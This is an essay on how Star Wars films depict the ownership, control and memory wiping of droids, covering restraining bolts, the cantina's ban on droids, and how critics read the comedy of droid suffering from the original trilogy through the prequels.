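# Droid servitude in Star Wars and the comedy of droid liberation

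## How droids are owned and controlled in Star Wars

Star Wars is an American media franchise about wars between republics, rebels and an evil Empire in a distant galaxy. George Lucas wrote and directed the first film, released in 1977. His company, Lucasfilm, which Disney bought in 2012, has since added eleven more live-action films, an animated one, and many television series, novels, comics and games. Humans and many alien species live alongside robots, which they call droids. They also own the droids, which is so ordinary that the characters rarely remark on it.

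Lucas began the film series in the middle of its story and went back to the beginning 22 years later.

| Films, in story order | Released | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Prequels (Episodes I–III) | 1999, 2002, 2005 | The Republic turns into the Empire, and Anakin Skywalker, once a slave boy, becomes the villain Darth Vader |
| *The Clone Wars* (animated; opens a TV series) | 2008 | Between Episodes II and III |
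| *Solo* | 2018 | About ten years before the 1977 film; the youth of the smuggler Han Solo |
| *Rogue One* | 2016 | Directly before the 1977 film |
| Original trilogy (Episodes IV–VI) | 1977, 1980, 1983 | Anakin's children, Luke Skywalker and Princess Leia, help to bring down the Empire |
| *The Mandalorian and Grogu* | 2026 | After the Empire's defeat |
| Sequel trilogy (Episodes VII–IX) | 2015, 2017, 2019 | A new generation fights the First Order, an offshoot of the Empire |

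Not all of the printed material has the same standing. On April 25, 2014, Lucasfilm explained in *The Legendary Star Wars Expanded Universe Turns a New Page* that Lucas had only ever treated the films and the *Clone Wars* series as canon, the fixed events that every other story has to agree with. New books, comics and games would from then on share one continuity with the screen stories. The company kept the older novels, comics and games in print under the name Legends, which new writers may borrow from but need not follow. Lucasfilm's website gave the change an honorable mention in *Biggest Star Wars Moments of 2014*.

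This matters for droids because the fullest account of how people own them, Daniel Wallace's 2006 reference book *Star Wars: The New Essential Guide to Droids*, predates the change. Its publisher calls it the official technical guide. *The Life of Droids* (Gibbons, Denton and Yu, 2025), an essay with photographs about the suffering of machines in the films, quotes it at length. Details below that come from Wallace's guide and not from any film are marked as guidebook detail.

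### What a droid is

In Star Wars any robot is a droid, whatever its shape. The word is short for "android", a robot made to look human, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction still describes droids as typically humanoid. Lucas first used the word in a script draft of January 1975, and Lucasfilm has held it as a trademark since 1977, but it is older than that. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Droid* entry credits the American writer Mari Wolf with the word. In *Robots of the World! Arise!* (Wolf, 1952), a magazine story about robot autonomy, robots roam a city and stop others in the street. The passage, reproduced on Wiktionary's *Citations:droid* page, lists "household Robs, commercial Droids, all of them", who quit work and join the march. Nobody has established whether Lucas knew the story, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wolf, Mari* entry.

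Two types of droid matter most among the main characters. A protocol droid is a humanoid translator and expert in etiquette, such as the golden, anxious C-3PO. An astromech is a small wheeled machine that repairs starships and helps navigate them, such as R2-D2, who speaks in whistles and beeps. The prequels add the battle droid, a cheap, mass-produced robot soldier. Other droids include medical droids, assassins, interrogators, miners and walking power packs. Reference books sort droids into five classes by skill, from medicine and mathematics at the top to menial labor at the bottom. Living beings of every species are called "organics".

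Wallace's 2006 guide distinguishes droids from robots by their self-aware consciousness and from computers by their ability to move themselves. The films do show droids moving on their own, but the claim that they are conscious is the guide's position, and both characters in the stories and Lucas himself have disputed it.

### Manufacture and sale

Most droids are built to do a job. In the extract on Random House's *Star Wars* page for the guide, Wallace describes droids negotiating treaties, curing plagues, burning garbage, nursing children and killing enemies, and he calls their manufacture a lucrative industry. All the business details come from the guidebook. Two firms, Cybot Galactica and Industrial Automaton, dominate the trade. Two planets, Mechis III and Telti, consist of automated factories that need almost no living staff. A company called Accutronics grew rich by persuading families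 to see metal machines as loving caregivers. Another, Genetech, replaced thousands of assembly workers with droids, which contributed to an anti-droid movement. The films show little of how droids are made. The 2002 film includes a factory where machines assemble battle droids. C-3PO was built by the young Anakin in his room.

Droids then pass from owner to owner. On the desert planet Tatooine, small hooded scavengers called Jawas disable stray droids with homemade weapons, drag them to their huge tracked vehicles, repair them and sell them to farmers who have few other choices. R2-D2 has served the queen and senator Padmé Amidala, then Anakin, then Luke. These details come from the character notes beside *Restraining Bolt*, an entry in Lucasfilm's online databank.

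A droid's owner is called its "master", even by the droid. In *Star Wars Episode IV A New Hope* (Lucas, 1976), a late script draft whose wording can differ from the finished film, C-3PO introduces Luke to R2-D2 as "our new master" shortly after Luke's uncle Owen buys the pair from Jawas. C-3PO says their last master was a Captain Antilles, and relays R2-D2's claim that he is the property of Obi-Wan Kenobi. Over dinner Luke worries that the R2 unit might have been stolen, and Owen answers, "It belongs to us now." Neither man considers whether anyone but the previous owner has been wronged.

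According to Wallace, people often seize droids that have no owner, wipe their memories by force and sell them at public auction, though this claim too comes only from the guidebook. On this account, losing a master does not usually make a droid free, but a few assassin droids and bounty hunters in the stories work for themselves. Wallace also writes that many owners treat droids as chattel, the legal term for movable property, while people who have kept the same droid for years find a loyal friend in it. He does not present that friendship as a reason to give up ownership.

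### The restraining bolt

Owners use restraining bolts to stop their droids from leaving and to limit them to the behaviors the owners want. Lucasfilm's databank defines the bolt as a small cylinder that limits a droid's actions once connected to the droid's systems. The bolt works with a "caller", a small handheld device that makes the droid stop what it is doing and report to its master.

Wallace's guide describes the bolt as a signal disrupter, usually fixed to a prominent spot on the droid's body. When the owner presses the caller, the bolt bypasses the droid's "motivational programming" and forces a particular action, such as switching itself off. This implies that the droid has motives of its own, which would otherwise lead it to do something else. Archivum's *Restraining bolt* page, which is weaker evidence because fans wrote it, lists the caller's three usual commands ("Come," "Halt"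 and "Orders") and adds that some droids dread the very idea of a bolt.

In the 1976 draft, the control box works on C-3PO but not on R2-D2, who has persuaded Luke to remove his bolt. R2-D2 tells Luke, through C-3PO, that the bolt is interfering with a recorded message, and Luke levers it off with a bar, reasoning that so small a droid could hardly run away. When Luke later returns to the garage, he finds it apparently empty and switches on his control box. It hums, and C-3PO lets out a short yell and pops up from behind a parked craft, begging Luke not to deactivate him. R2-D2 has already left to find Obi-Wan. The University of Illinois Library's *Script Context*, an exhibit on the drafts, notes that R2-D2's trick was missing from earlier versions. By adding it, Lucas made R2-D2 bring about his own escape by getting round the device meant to hold him.

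The caller is the most visible means of control, but any owner can also switch a droid off. C-3PO's plea shows that he sees this as a threat.

### The memory wipe

A memory wipe erases some or all of a droid's memories, and often the personality that grew out of them. Owners order wipes for different reasons.

When Owen hears the name Obi-Wan Kenobi, he tells Luke to take R2-D2 into town the next day and have the droid's memory "flushed". He wants to end Obi-Wan's earlier claim to the droid and keep Luke from meeting him. Other wipes protect secrets. Archivum's *Memory wipe* page, another fan compilation, lists several. After the events of the 2005 film, the senator Bail Organa has C-3PO wiped so that he cannot reveal who Leia's real father is. The bounty hunter Cad Bane kidnaps C-3PO and R2-D2, extracts the plan of the Senate building from them and erases their memory of the episode to hide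 what he did. During the Clone Wars, the Republic's forces are supposed to wipe astromechs after every mission in case the enemy captures them. Anakin ignores this rule for R2-D2, which annoys his superiors.

According to Lucasfilm's databank entry for the astromech *C2-B5*, Imperial technicians often wipe their droids' memories to keep them subservient, while the Rebel Alliance allows its droids independence. Background material on the franchise suggests that a droid that goes years without a wipe develops quirks, and eventually a character, from its accumulated experience. On this view, R2-D2 and C-3PO are so vivid partly because they have gone long stretches without a wipe.

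The Empire and the rebels differ less clearly than the databank entry suggests. Organa, one of the rebellion's founders, has C-3PO's memory wiped to protect a child, which is a good reason, but C-3PO still loses his past. It happens again in the 2019 film. SlashFilm's *Star Wars Is Still Trying To Explain A Major Rise Of Skywalker* recounts that the heroes need a translation buried in C-3PO's programming, and a droid expert can extract it only by erasing his memory entirely. Wiping a droid to make it servile is treated as villainous, but the heroes' wipes are treated as regrettable necessities.

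A memory wipe is not always permanent. Archivum describes droids who glimpse memories that should have been erased, and in The Rise of Skywalker (2019), R2-D2 restores most of C-3PO's memory from a backup.

Public prejudice makes all these practices easier. Under the Empire, according to the fan wiki copy on BreezeWiki, people who remembered the battle droids of the Clone Wars feared or distrusted all droids. Many kept fitting them with restraining bolts and wiping their memories, and some establishments refused them entry, as a bar does in the 1977 film.

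### Slavery among living beings

The stories also contain literal slavery, and they clearly present it as wrong. In the 1999 film, Padmé meets Anakin, a small boy, in a junk shop on Tatooine and discovers that he and his mother, Shmi, are slaves. In Lucasfilm's *Defining Moments* series, the company historian Lucas O. Seastrom describes her bewilderment and the boy's defensive answer, "I'm a person and my name is Anakin." She apologizes. At dinner later, in an exchange quoted on Shmoop's *Star Wars* study page, she still cannot believe it and appeals to the Republic's antislavery laws. Shmi replies that the Republic does not exist out there. A Jedi knight soon finds a way to free the boy.

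Anakin leaves C-3PO behind, unfinished and still owned. He promises to make sure his mother doesn't sell the droid, and C-3PO, alarmed, repeats, "Sell me?" Padmé is shocked that a boy can be owned, yet Lucasfilm lists her first among R2-D2's masters.

The legal difference depends on the word "sentient", which ordinarily means able to feel and to have a point of view, though characters in Star Wars also use it to mean a person. Wookieepedia's *Droid rights* page, a fan article that draws here on a companion book to *Solo*, describes a Galactic Constitution that declares all sentients equal and outlaws slavery. Opponents of droid rights can accept those rules and still defend owning droids by denying that droids are sentient. Supporters, including L3-37 from *Solo*, hold that droids are sentient too. They call the restraining bolt a form of slavery and ask why anyone would recommend wiping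 out a droid's personality quirks if droids had no personality.

Denying sentience has also been used to justify slavery elsewhere in the franchise. According to Screen Rant, the Empire loosened the old laws and declared certain species non-sentient so that it could enslave them. These included the Wookiees, the tall, furred species to which Han Solo's co-pilot Chewbacca belongs. Viewers can see that Chewbacca is sentient, but most of the heroes act on a similar assumption about droids.

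In the introduction to his guide, Wallace calls C-3PO and R2-D2 "just as human as anyone else in the cast" and compares them to Laurel and Hardy. A few pages later, he describes the companies that make and sell droids. The films present the two as lovable characters, but they also show the heroes buying them, controlling them with restraining bolts and erasing their memories.

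## The original trilogy, 1977 to 1983: two owned machines as comic heroes

Lucas modeled C-3PO and R2-D2 on two peasants in Akira Kurosawa's 1958 film *The Hidden Fortress*. In that film a general has to get a princess home across enemy lines, and the audience follows much of the journey through Tahei and Matashichi, two greedy, quarrelsome men who stumble into it. Lucas later said he had wanted to tell his own story the same way, through "the two lowliest characters", the droids, and called this "the strongest influence" of Kurosawa's film on his. Upworthy's *‘The Hidden Fortress’* quotes the remarks at length. Lucas made them in an interview with the Criterion Collection, a home-video publisher. /Film's *‘Star Wars’ Owes a Great Debt to Akira Kurosawa’s ‘The Hidden Fortress’* dates the interview to 2001, so he was recalling the choice more than twenty years after the first *Star Wars* film.

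Lucas also borrowed the peasants' captivity. In both films, the pair split up within ten minutes and meet again when captors sell them into bondage, according to the BFI's *How Star Wars conquered cinema with help from The Hidden Fortress*. The peasants escape and help the princess because they are promised gold, but the droids serve out of loyalty to their masters. Kurosawa's pair are also much nastier. In a Film Threat review, Brad Cook (2014) found them rotten and conniving from start to finish, whereas C-3PO gradually softens toward his companion. Lucas's droids keep the peasants' low rank but not their greed, and apart from R2-D2's secret mission, they want little beyond safety and each other's company.

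Lucas's first feature, *THX 1138* (1971), had cold, mechanical robot policemen. In a newsletter for Martin Luther King Day, the literary scholar Cyrus Patell argues that Lucas set out to do the opposite in Star Wars, and that he chose the word "droid" to escape the bad associations of "robot", which comes from a Czech word for forced labor (Patell 2022, *Notes on a Galaxy Far, Far Away*). The new name removed the reference to forced labor, but the droids in the film still work for whoever owns them.

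The film opens from the point of view of the two captive droids, then mainly follows Luke, one of their buyers. The shooting script had three early scenes of Luke among the droids' adventures, but the finished film leaves them out, so Luke first appears when his family buys the droids, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Early Scenes with Luke*. According to Forces of Geek (2014), the droids carry the film until Luke arrives, and then it becomes his.

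### Capture and sale

The published screenplay, *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)* (1979), differs in places from the finished film. In it, the droids survive the opening battle because an Imperial captain sees no reason to fire on an escape pod with "no life forms" aboard. A few scenes later, C-3PO complains as he trudges through the desert, "We seem to be made to suffer. It's our lot in life." Patell compares the two lines and concludes that C-3PO, at least, thinks of himself as a life form. The complaint is also a joke, because C-3PO grumbles like an overworked butler.

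The two droids argue and separate. C-3PO spots a Jawa vehicle on the horizon, waves and shouts that he is saved. The joke is at his expense, because the Jawas capture him too. The filmmakers treat R2-D2's capture more like a horror film. He rolls alone through a canyon at sunset, hears a noise and stops. The Jawas hit him with a ray, and he squeaks and topples over. The fall is funny, but inside the vehicle his lamp passes over "grotesquely twisted and maimed" astromechs, and he whimpers. C-3PO then recognizes him and throws his arms around him. When the vehicle stops, C-3PO asks whether the Jawas will melt them down, a reasonable fear given that the hold is full of scrap.

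Most of the comedy in the sale comes from C-3PO's eagerness to please. When Owen says he doesn't need a protocol droid, C-3PO answers at once that he has thirty secondary functions and that his first job was programming machines very similar to Owen's. "All right; shut up!" Owen says, buying him, and C-3PO replies, "Shutting up, sir." R2-D2, whom Owen has passed over, gives a sad beep and starts after his friend, but a Jawa zaps him with a control box. R2-D2 gets his chance only because the red astromech Owen chose blows a part out of its head. C-3PO then taps Luke on the shoulder and recommends R2-D2 as "a real bargain".

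According to the University of Illinois Library, Owen and the Jawas settled on R2-D2 by themselves in earlier drafts, and Lucas added C-3PO's recommendation in the shooting script of March 1976. The change makes the scene warmer, since one friend now saves another. It also means that C-3PO has to help sell R2-D2 to keep him. Luke and Owen treat it as a purchase and don't notice that the droids are afraid of being parted.

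Luke is kind to the droids in the garage. He cleans R2-D2, lets C-3PO soak in an oil bath and tells him to drop the "sir". He also slams down a wrench and complains that he will never get off the farm. C-3PO, whom Luke's family has owned for perhaps an hour, asks if he can help. At dinner Owen orders the memory wipe, and Luke objects only that Obi-Wan might come looking for his droid. Luke then says he hopes to apply to the Academy this year if the new droids work out. The scene has no jokes, and its sadness is all about Luke, who wants to leave but isn't allowed to.

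R2-D2 persuades Luke to remove his restraining bolt, and Lucas presents the trick as a clever child's mischief. The droid pretends to notice the princess's hologram for the first time, then shuts it off as soon as the bolt is gone. C-3PO is mortified. When he and Luke catch up with the runaway, C-3PO insists that Luke is the "rightful owner" and suggests deactivating "the little fugitive" for the trip home, but Luke declines. Soon afterward, Obi-Wan rescues Luke from desert raiders, and Luke tells him that he has never seen such devotion in a droid, meaning R2-D2's devotion to a former master.

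During the raiders' attack, C-3PO falls off a cliff and loses an arm. He urges Luke to leave him behind, but Luke refuses. In the screenplay, Luke later repairs the arm at Obi-Wan's house and starts to put the restraining bolt back on. C-3PO looks at him nervously. Luke thinks about it and lays the bolt on the table. The exchange is silent and easy to miss, but it is the closest the screenplay comes to having Luke consider what the bolt means to the droid.

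### The cantina and the Death Star

Luke, Obi-Wan and the droids go to a spaceport bar to hire a pilot. "We don't serve their kind here!" the bartender shouts. Luke, dazzled by the crowd, doesn't know whom he means, and the bartender explains that the droids will have to wait outside. Luke asks them to go because he doesn't want any trouble. C-3PO heartily agrees and seems relieved to leave, a small joke at the end of a tense scene. R2-D2 gives no opinion, and neither Luke nor Obi-Wan argues with the bartender.

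Patell writes that the bartender's refusal to serve droids reminded American audiences in 1977 of the civil rights movement, which had fought segregated lunch counters within living memory. The refusal is more striking because the bar welcomes many kinds of aliens, some with tentacles, but keeps out C-3PO, a polite translator. Daring Fireball's *‘We Don’t Serve Their Kind Here’* (2026), in which a viewer who saw the film at about kindergarten age recalls the scene, points out that this is the film's first crowd of wildly different aliens.

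Lucas has confirmed that the cantina's ban on droids was deliberate. At the Cannes film festival in May 2024, he answered the charge that his films were too white by saying that the only beings his galaxy discriminated against were droids. "People are always discriminating against something," he said, in remarks reported in MickeyBlog's *George Lucas Hits Back at Critics* (2024), and he connected the ban with present attitudes to AI. Looper's *George Lucas Fired Back At Critics* describes the ban as a point about prejudice. His explanation fits the bartender better than it fits Luke, who owns the two droids he sends outside, or Obi-Wan, who has just told a stormtrooper that they are for sale. Obi-Wan is bluffing, but the bluff works because selling droids is normal.

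On the Death Star, the Empire's battle station, Luke, Leia, Han and Chewbacca fall into a garbage compactor whose walls begin to close. C-3PO has switched off his communicator and misses Luke's calls. R2-D2 stops the walls just in time, and C-3PO hears screaming over the link. "Curse my metal body! I wasn't fast enough," he cries. "My poor master!" The scene is funny because the audience can see that they are screaming for joy. C-3PO's grief is still real, and so is his guilt, since he did turn the communicator off. Luke tells him that he did great.

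The next gag has no such dark undertone. After the escape, C-3PO lies tangled in sparking wires, wailing that he is melting and that it is all R2-D2's fault, while the others celebrate. The University of Illinois Library notes that the shooting script placed this near the start of the film, during the first battle. The filmmakers could move it so far because the plot does not depend on it.

Before the final attack, a crew chief offers to replace Luke's battered astromech with a new one. Luke, who has been through a lot with "that little droid", answers, "Not on your life!" C-3PO tells R2-D2 to come back, since R2-D2 wouldn't want C-3PO's life to get boring. Darth Vader then shoots R2-D2, who shrieks and goes silent. When the ground crew lifts the burned droid out of the fighter, C-3PO begs them to repair his friend and says he will "gladly donate" any of his parts they can use. The offer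 is serious, though its phrasing is a little comic. Luke is worried too, but he assures C-3PO that R2-D2 will be all right.

### Cloud City and Jabba's palace

*The Empire Strikes Back* (1980) gives C-3PO more to endure and makes more jokes about it. He keeps telling Han the odds against survival. When he suggests surrender, Leia switches him off mid-sentence, and Han thanks her. Later, at Cloud City, stormtroopers blast him to pieces, and Chewbacca finds the parts among workers who are about to melt them down. Chewbacca both rescues him and makes him look ridiculous. He fights to get the parts back and rebuilds what he can, but puts the head on backward, then carries the half-finished droid on his back through a gun battle while C-3PO complains all the way.

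In *Return of the Jedi* (1983), Luke gives R2-D2 and C-3PO to Jabba the Hutt, the gangster holding Han prisoner. The droids arrive with a recorded hologram of Luke, and the script extract *In Jabba the Hutt's Throne Room* includes the full exchange. Luke offers the droids as a token of goodwill and says they are hardworking and will serve Jabba well. C-3PO tells R2-D2 that he must be playing the wrong message. On the way to the dungeon, C-3PO wonders what came over Luke: "Is it something I did? He never expressed any unhappiness with my work."

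Luke gives the two droids to Jabba as part of a plan to rescue Han. R2-D2 has Luke's lightsaber hidden in his head and seems to know the plan, but nobody has told C-3PO. He learns that Jabba disintegrated his last translator, gets a new restraining bolt and goes to work in the throne room. When Luke arrives, C-3PO exclaims that his master has come to rescue him, but Luke demands Han and Chewbacca. The filmmakers play all of this for laughs, and the comedy depends on C-3PO believing that he has lost his place with Luke through some fault of his own.

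Jabba also keeps living slaves. When a dancer, Oola, pulls against her chain, he drops her into a monster's pit. After he catches Leia trying to free Han, he keeps her chained by the neck, and the stage directions call him her "new master". The film doesn't present her captivity as a misunderstanding about her work, and she eventually strangles him with the chain. C-3PO works as a translator beside the same throne, with a bolt on his chest.

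Between the gift and the rescue, the two droids are sent to the room where EV-9D9, also a droid, assigns jobs to Jabba's new droids. She tells the angrily beeping R2-D2 that he is feisty but will soon learn some respect, while another droid screams behind her. The fan blog Star Wars Aficionado (2023) describes a boxy power droid hanging upside down with burned feet and a medical droid coming apart on a rack. According to the blog, hidden puppeteers worked the medical droid, which was a lightweight prop. Lucasfilm's databank entry *EV-9D9* calls the room a torture chamber and blames a quirk in her programming that makes her enjoy dismembering other droids. Some viewers no doubt laugh at the absurd sight of a walking power pack shrieking over its feet, but the scene makes sense only if the droid is in pain, because otherwise there is no torture and R2-D2 has no reason to be afraid.

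Luke does remember his own two droids as the heroes flee Jabba's burning barge. He calls out not to forget them, and magnets lift them from the sand. Later in the film, the Ewoks, small furry forest people, take C-3PO for a god and prepare to cook his friends in his honor. The joke briefly reverses his rank, though he still takes orders from Luke.

### What critics noticed at the time

The American critic Jonathan Rosenbaum (1977), who disliked the first film's cheerful emptiness, thought the droids were meant to be ridiculous. In *The solitary pleasure of Star Wars*, he counted C-3PO's chatter and R2-D2's chirping, along with Luke's idealism and Leia's temper, among the "'cute' objects of delighted audience ridicule". He also thought the robots had more personality than the actors. He objected to the Jawas as a caricature of stingy Jewish merchants, but raised no objection to their selling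 droids.

Dan Rubey's essay *Star Wars: Not so long ago, not so far away* (1978), published in *Jump Cut*, an American journal of politically minded film criticism, has a section headed "Robots, Wookies and Racism". Rubey places Luke near the bottom by age and power, because he is a farm boy who must obey his uncle, but near the top by race, because he is human and the robots are not. Luke treats the robots as he wishes his uncle would treat him, and viewers take this as proof of his goodness. In Rubey's view, this makes the hierarchy look natural when Luke is on top, even though it looks unjust when he is under it.

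He compared the robots to Stepin Fetchit, the Black American film comedian of the 1930s whose shuffling servants came to typify demeaning roles. He wrote that the robots do society's real work, yet the bartender turns them away. He also thought they made ideal sidekicks because they accept their place, cannot compete with the hero, and will not strike for higher wages at a dangerous moment. The robots applaud at the closing ceremony while Luke and Han receive medals.

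Rubey's concern, though, was with people. He argued that the film draws on and supports racist habits of thought, not that it treats robots in a racist way. He took the robots to stand for human workers and called them "a metallic Laurel and Hardy". (Wallace's guide made the same comparison in 2006 as a compliment.) He read C-3PO's constant fear of the scrap heap as a safe, funny way for audiences to approach their own fear of death, since a droid's arm can be reattached and R2-D2 returns as good as new. He did not discuss the restraining bolt or Owen's order to erase R2-D2's memory, two parts of the story in which being a machine makes servitude worse. Their importance is hard to see if the droids are only people in disguise.

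Seven years later, the same journal published Jon Lewis's *Return of the Jedi* (1985), which applied the French theorist Guy Debord's ideas about mass spectacle to the third film. Lewis agreed with Rubey in general but thought the droids were an exception. He observed that stormtroopers die as interchangeable bodies, while the droids have personalities and "scream as they are branded in Jabba's dungeon". As members of the rebel alliance they become active bearers of democracy, and "Here droids are people, too." Lewis questioned the ethics of Luke's raid on the palace, which he saw as a flattering picture of American intervention abroad, but he did not object to Luke getting the droids inside by giving them away. That omission is odd if the droids are people, especially since Lewis credited them with more humanity than the other two critics did.

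### Does the comedy wash away the sympathy?

Gibbons and colleagues made the sharpest complaint about the humor in a 2025 essay, forty years after Lewis. They use the term "droidean corporeal horror" for the scenes in the Jawas' hold, the scrap room on Cloud City and Jabba's dungeon, where droids shake, beep or screech in what looks like fear or pain. They argue that the films present droid suffering as comedy "in each story line", and that any hint of sympathy is "washed away by the pantomime of droid misfortune". They compare the filmmakers to Victor Frankenstein, who makes a living thing and fails to care for it, and ask whether the spectacle numbs viewers to the suffering of others. They suggest that viewers feel permitted to laugh partly because of doubts about whether droids think, which the prequels put into words.

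This description doesn't fit the whole trilogy. C-3PO's offer of his own parts and R2-D2's whimper among the wrecks are not pantomime. Luke's refusal of a replacement astromech makes sense only to viewers who have come to care about R2-D2. Laughing at the droids may even have helped them care. The director J. J. Abrams, who saw the 1977 film at ten and later made two sequels, recalls in a passage quoted by Patell that viewers laughed at the droids almost at once, and also that "we fall in love". That is one fan's memory, but Gibbons and colleagues offer no evidence from audiences either, only their own reading of the scenes.

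The films often let the audience feel it when a droid is hurt or in danger, but when a droid suffers because someone owns him, they usually deflect with a joke. C-3PO launches into sales patter when he is terrified of not being sold, and he worries about his job performance when he is shocked to learn that he has been given away. In Jabba's palace, the audience laughs at him for not understanding the plan rather than at Luke for leaving him out of it.

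The sympathy also extends to only two droids. Patell argues that the films use droids as a moral test, in which good characters treat them as individuals worthy of respect and bad ones treat them as disposable. Luke passes this test with R2-D2 and C-3PO. The red astromech that broke down at the sale goes back to the Jawas, along with the other droids that Owen did not want. Stormtroopers then attack the Jawas' vehicle and kill its crew. In the *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*, Obi-Wan, C-3PO and R2-D2 stay behind to burn the Jawas' bodies, but nobody looks in the hold for droids.

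## The prequels and Lucas's statements on droid minds, 1999 to 2005

Lucas returned to Star Wars in 1999 with *The Phantom Menace*, in which a nine-year-old slave, Anakin, builds C-3PO to help his mother, Shmi. Anakin tells Padmé that a gangster bought him and Shmi when he was about three, then lost them betting on races. He also explains that every slave carries a hidden transmitter, and that the owners blow up anyone who tries to escape.

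In the *Phantom Menace* screenplay, which differs in places from the finished film, C-3PO asks "Sell me?" in alarm on the day Anakin goes free. Before leaving, Anakin promises Shmi that he will become a Jedi and come back to free her, but he promises C-3PO only that Shmi won't sell him. Anakin understands that a droid might mind being sold, but it doesn't occur to him that a droid might want to be free. C-3PO doesn't ask for freedom either. He calls Anakin "Master", wishes him well and says he would like the outer plating that Anakin never got round to adding.

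By *Attack of the Clones* (2002), set ten years later, a farmer has bought Shmi, freed her and married her. C-3PO still works for the household. Gibbons and colleagues liken Anakin to Frankenstein for abandoning his creation, but they note that C-3PO, unlike Frankenstein's creature, bears no grudge. He is delighted to see "the maker" again. After Shmi's death he leaves with Anakin and Padmé, without any discussion of whether he wants to.

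R2-D2 first appears in the prequels as one of several repair droids sent onto a ship's hull under fire. Gunfire knocks the others into space, and he restores the shields alone. The queen commends the droid, asks "what is its number?" and has a handmaiden clean it, because "It deserves our gratitude." Nobody mentions the droids that were lost. The scene is partly a joke about human rank, since the handmaiden, Padmé, is the real queen and the woman giving orders is her decoy.

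### "If droids could think"

The best-known remark about droid minds in the prequels is Obi-Wan's joke in *Attack of the Clones*: "If droids could think there'd be none of us here." He has come to a diner to trace a poisoned dart that the Jedi's analysis droids could not identify. His friend Dex, the cook, recognizes it at once and teases him that the Jedi ought to know the difference between knowledge and wisdom. Obi-Wan makes the joke in reply.

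Lucas may only mean that thinking droids would have made the Jedi unnecessary. He may also mean that thinking droids would have wiped out living beings, so the survival of living beings shows that droids don't think. This second argument implies that a droid with a mind would have a reason to rebel. It also fails because Anakin can obviously think in the previous film, yet he hasn't rebelled because his owner can blow him up. Restraining bolts and memory wipes could likewise keep thinking droids from rebelling.

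Script extracts on the fan page *Jedi Detective Work* make the joke seem even weaker. In a scene Lucas cut from the theatrical version, the analysis droid tells Obi-Wan that if it can't say where the dart came from, nobody can. Soon afterward, Obi-Wan asks the Jedi's human archivist about a missing planet, and she assures him that anything absent from her records does not exist. She and the droid are equally confident and equally wrong, but nobody treats her mistake as evidence that she can't think.

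In the second draft, the waitress at the diner is a young woman named Hermione Bagwa. She greets Obi-Wan, asks suspiciously what he wants with Dex, and lowers her voice to warn the cook, whom she calls "honey", that the visitor looks like a Jedi. In the finished film, Lucas gives the waitress's lines to a droid. The wary, affectionate part written for a human still works when a machine plays it, in the same scene where Obi-Wan says that machines don't think.

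Lucas had written a similar joke before. In the *Phantom Menace* screenplay, two worker droids watch the Jedi arrive. One says the ship means trouble and adds, "don't you think?" The other, PK-4, who has just sneered at protocol droids as useless gearheads, answers, "I'm not made to think." Lucas cut the exchange but reused the name PK-4 in the next film's script for the analysis droid that fails to identify the dart.

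C-3PO shares Obi-Wan's prejudice, or at least applies it to his friend. When R2-D2 sets off to help Anakin and Padmé on Geonosis, C-3PO objects that the humans would have asked for help if they had wanted it. He says he understands human behavior because he is programmed to, then complains, "For a mechanic, you seem to do an excessive amount of thinking." Gibbons and colleagues ask whether somebody programmed R2-D2 to think too much, or only to look as if he does. The film leaves this unclear, but R2-D2 has decided to do something that nobody ordered and C-3PO opposes.

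Droids also exclude other droids. Gibbons and colleagues observe that a droid refuses to serve R2-D2 when he tries to fetch food for his humans. The scene repeats the cantina joke, with a droid in the bartender's place.

### Battle droids

The prequels needed enemies whom Jedi could cut down by the hundred in films for children. Pop Culture Detective's video essay *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars* (2020) argues that a robot army spares the audience the moral discomfort of mass killing, because nobody has to care about battle droids if they aren't alive. Battle droids can bring down a Jedi with massed firepower, but the main heroes go through them "like butter", as Discover's *Why Star Wars Space Nazis Shun Killer Robots* puts it.

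Although blank machines would have served that purpose, Lucas made these droids funny by giving them a little inner life. One says "Uh-oh" as the Jedi emerge from a room full of poison gas. Another stops Qui-Gon, the Jedi who later frees Anakin, and asks where he is taking his prisoners. When Qui-Gon says they are going to the capital, the droid stammers that this doesn't compute, then remembers to arrest him, and he cuts it down. In the screenplay, a droid reporting to its commanders on a viewscreen gets as far as "Not sure exactly what..." before a lightsaber slices it in half. The droids' catchphrase is "Roger, roger", and the official site's *8 Memorable Quotes from Droids* says they weren't always the brightest but followed orders.

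The same film also has slapstick without killing. During the podrace, a pit droid stands too close to an engine, gets sucked in and comes out the back badly bent. The pilot shouts, "Droids!" The joke would not work with a human mechanic, but it hardly depends on the droid having feelings. Feelings matter more in the jokes about battle droids, because the audience is laughing at their hesitation and dismay.

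Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist, described this double standard in the Nautilus article *Our Conflicted Feelings For R2-D2* (2016). He wrote that battle droids cry out when they are killed and sometimes show worry or fear, but viewers never get to know them as characters. Their fixed faces also make suffering easy to miss. Davies attributed people's ability to love one robot and cheer the destruction of another to an old intuitive brain working alongside a newer deliberate one. That explanation is rough, but his observation about faces and familiarity doesn't depend on it. The observation is about how viewers react, and gives no reason to think that R2-D2 can be afraid and a battle droid can't.

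The *Clone Wars* series kept the panicky battle droids and gave the Republic's soldiers a rude name for them, "clanker". It also built a story around Anakin's attachment to R2-D2. When R2-D2 goes missing after a battle, Obi-Wan advises Anakin to find a replacement. Obi-Wan then learns that the droid still carries military secrets, which provides an official reason for a rescue, but Anakin wants R2-D2 back because the droid is his friend.

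The oddest evidence about droid minds comes from the droid factory in *Attack of the Clones*. C-3PO, already appalled to see machines making machines, falls onto the assembly line, and the equipment attaches his head to a battle droid's body. He marches into battle, shoots at the Jedi and shouts for their deaths, then asks in horror what he has just said. R2-D2 eventually drags the head back to its own body while C-3PO makes puns. New hardware was enough to change what C-3PO did and said, which supports the view that droids are merely programmed, but his horror suggests that someone in that head was aware of the change.

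### The last words of the prequels

The dialogue in *Revenge of the Sith* (2005) ends with C-3PO learning that his memory will be wiped. After Padmé dies, Bail Organa, who is about to adopt her daughter Leia, hands C-3PO and R2-D2 to a Captain Antilles. He tells Antilles to treat them well, clean them up and "have the protocol droid's mind wiped." Organa then walks off. C-3PO says, "What?", R2-D2 chuckles, and C-3PO says, "Oh, no!" IMDb lists these as the film's last lines. The remaining scenes, including Padmé's funeral, have no dialogue.

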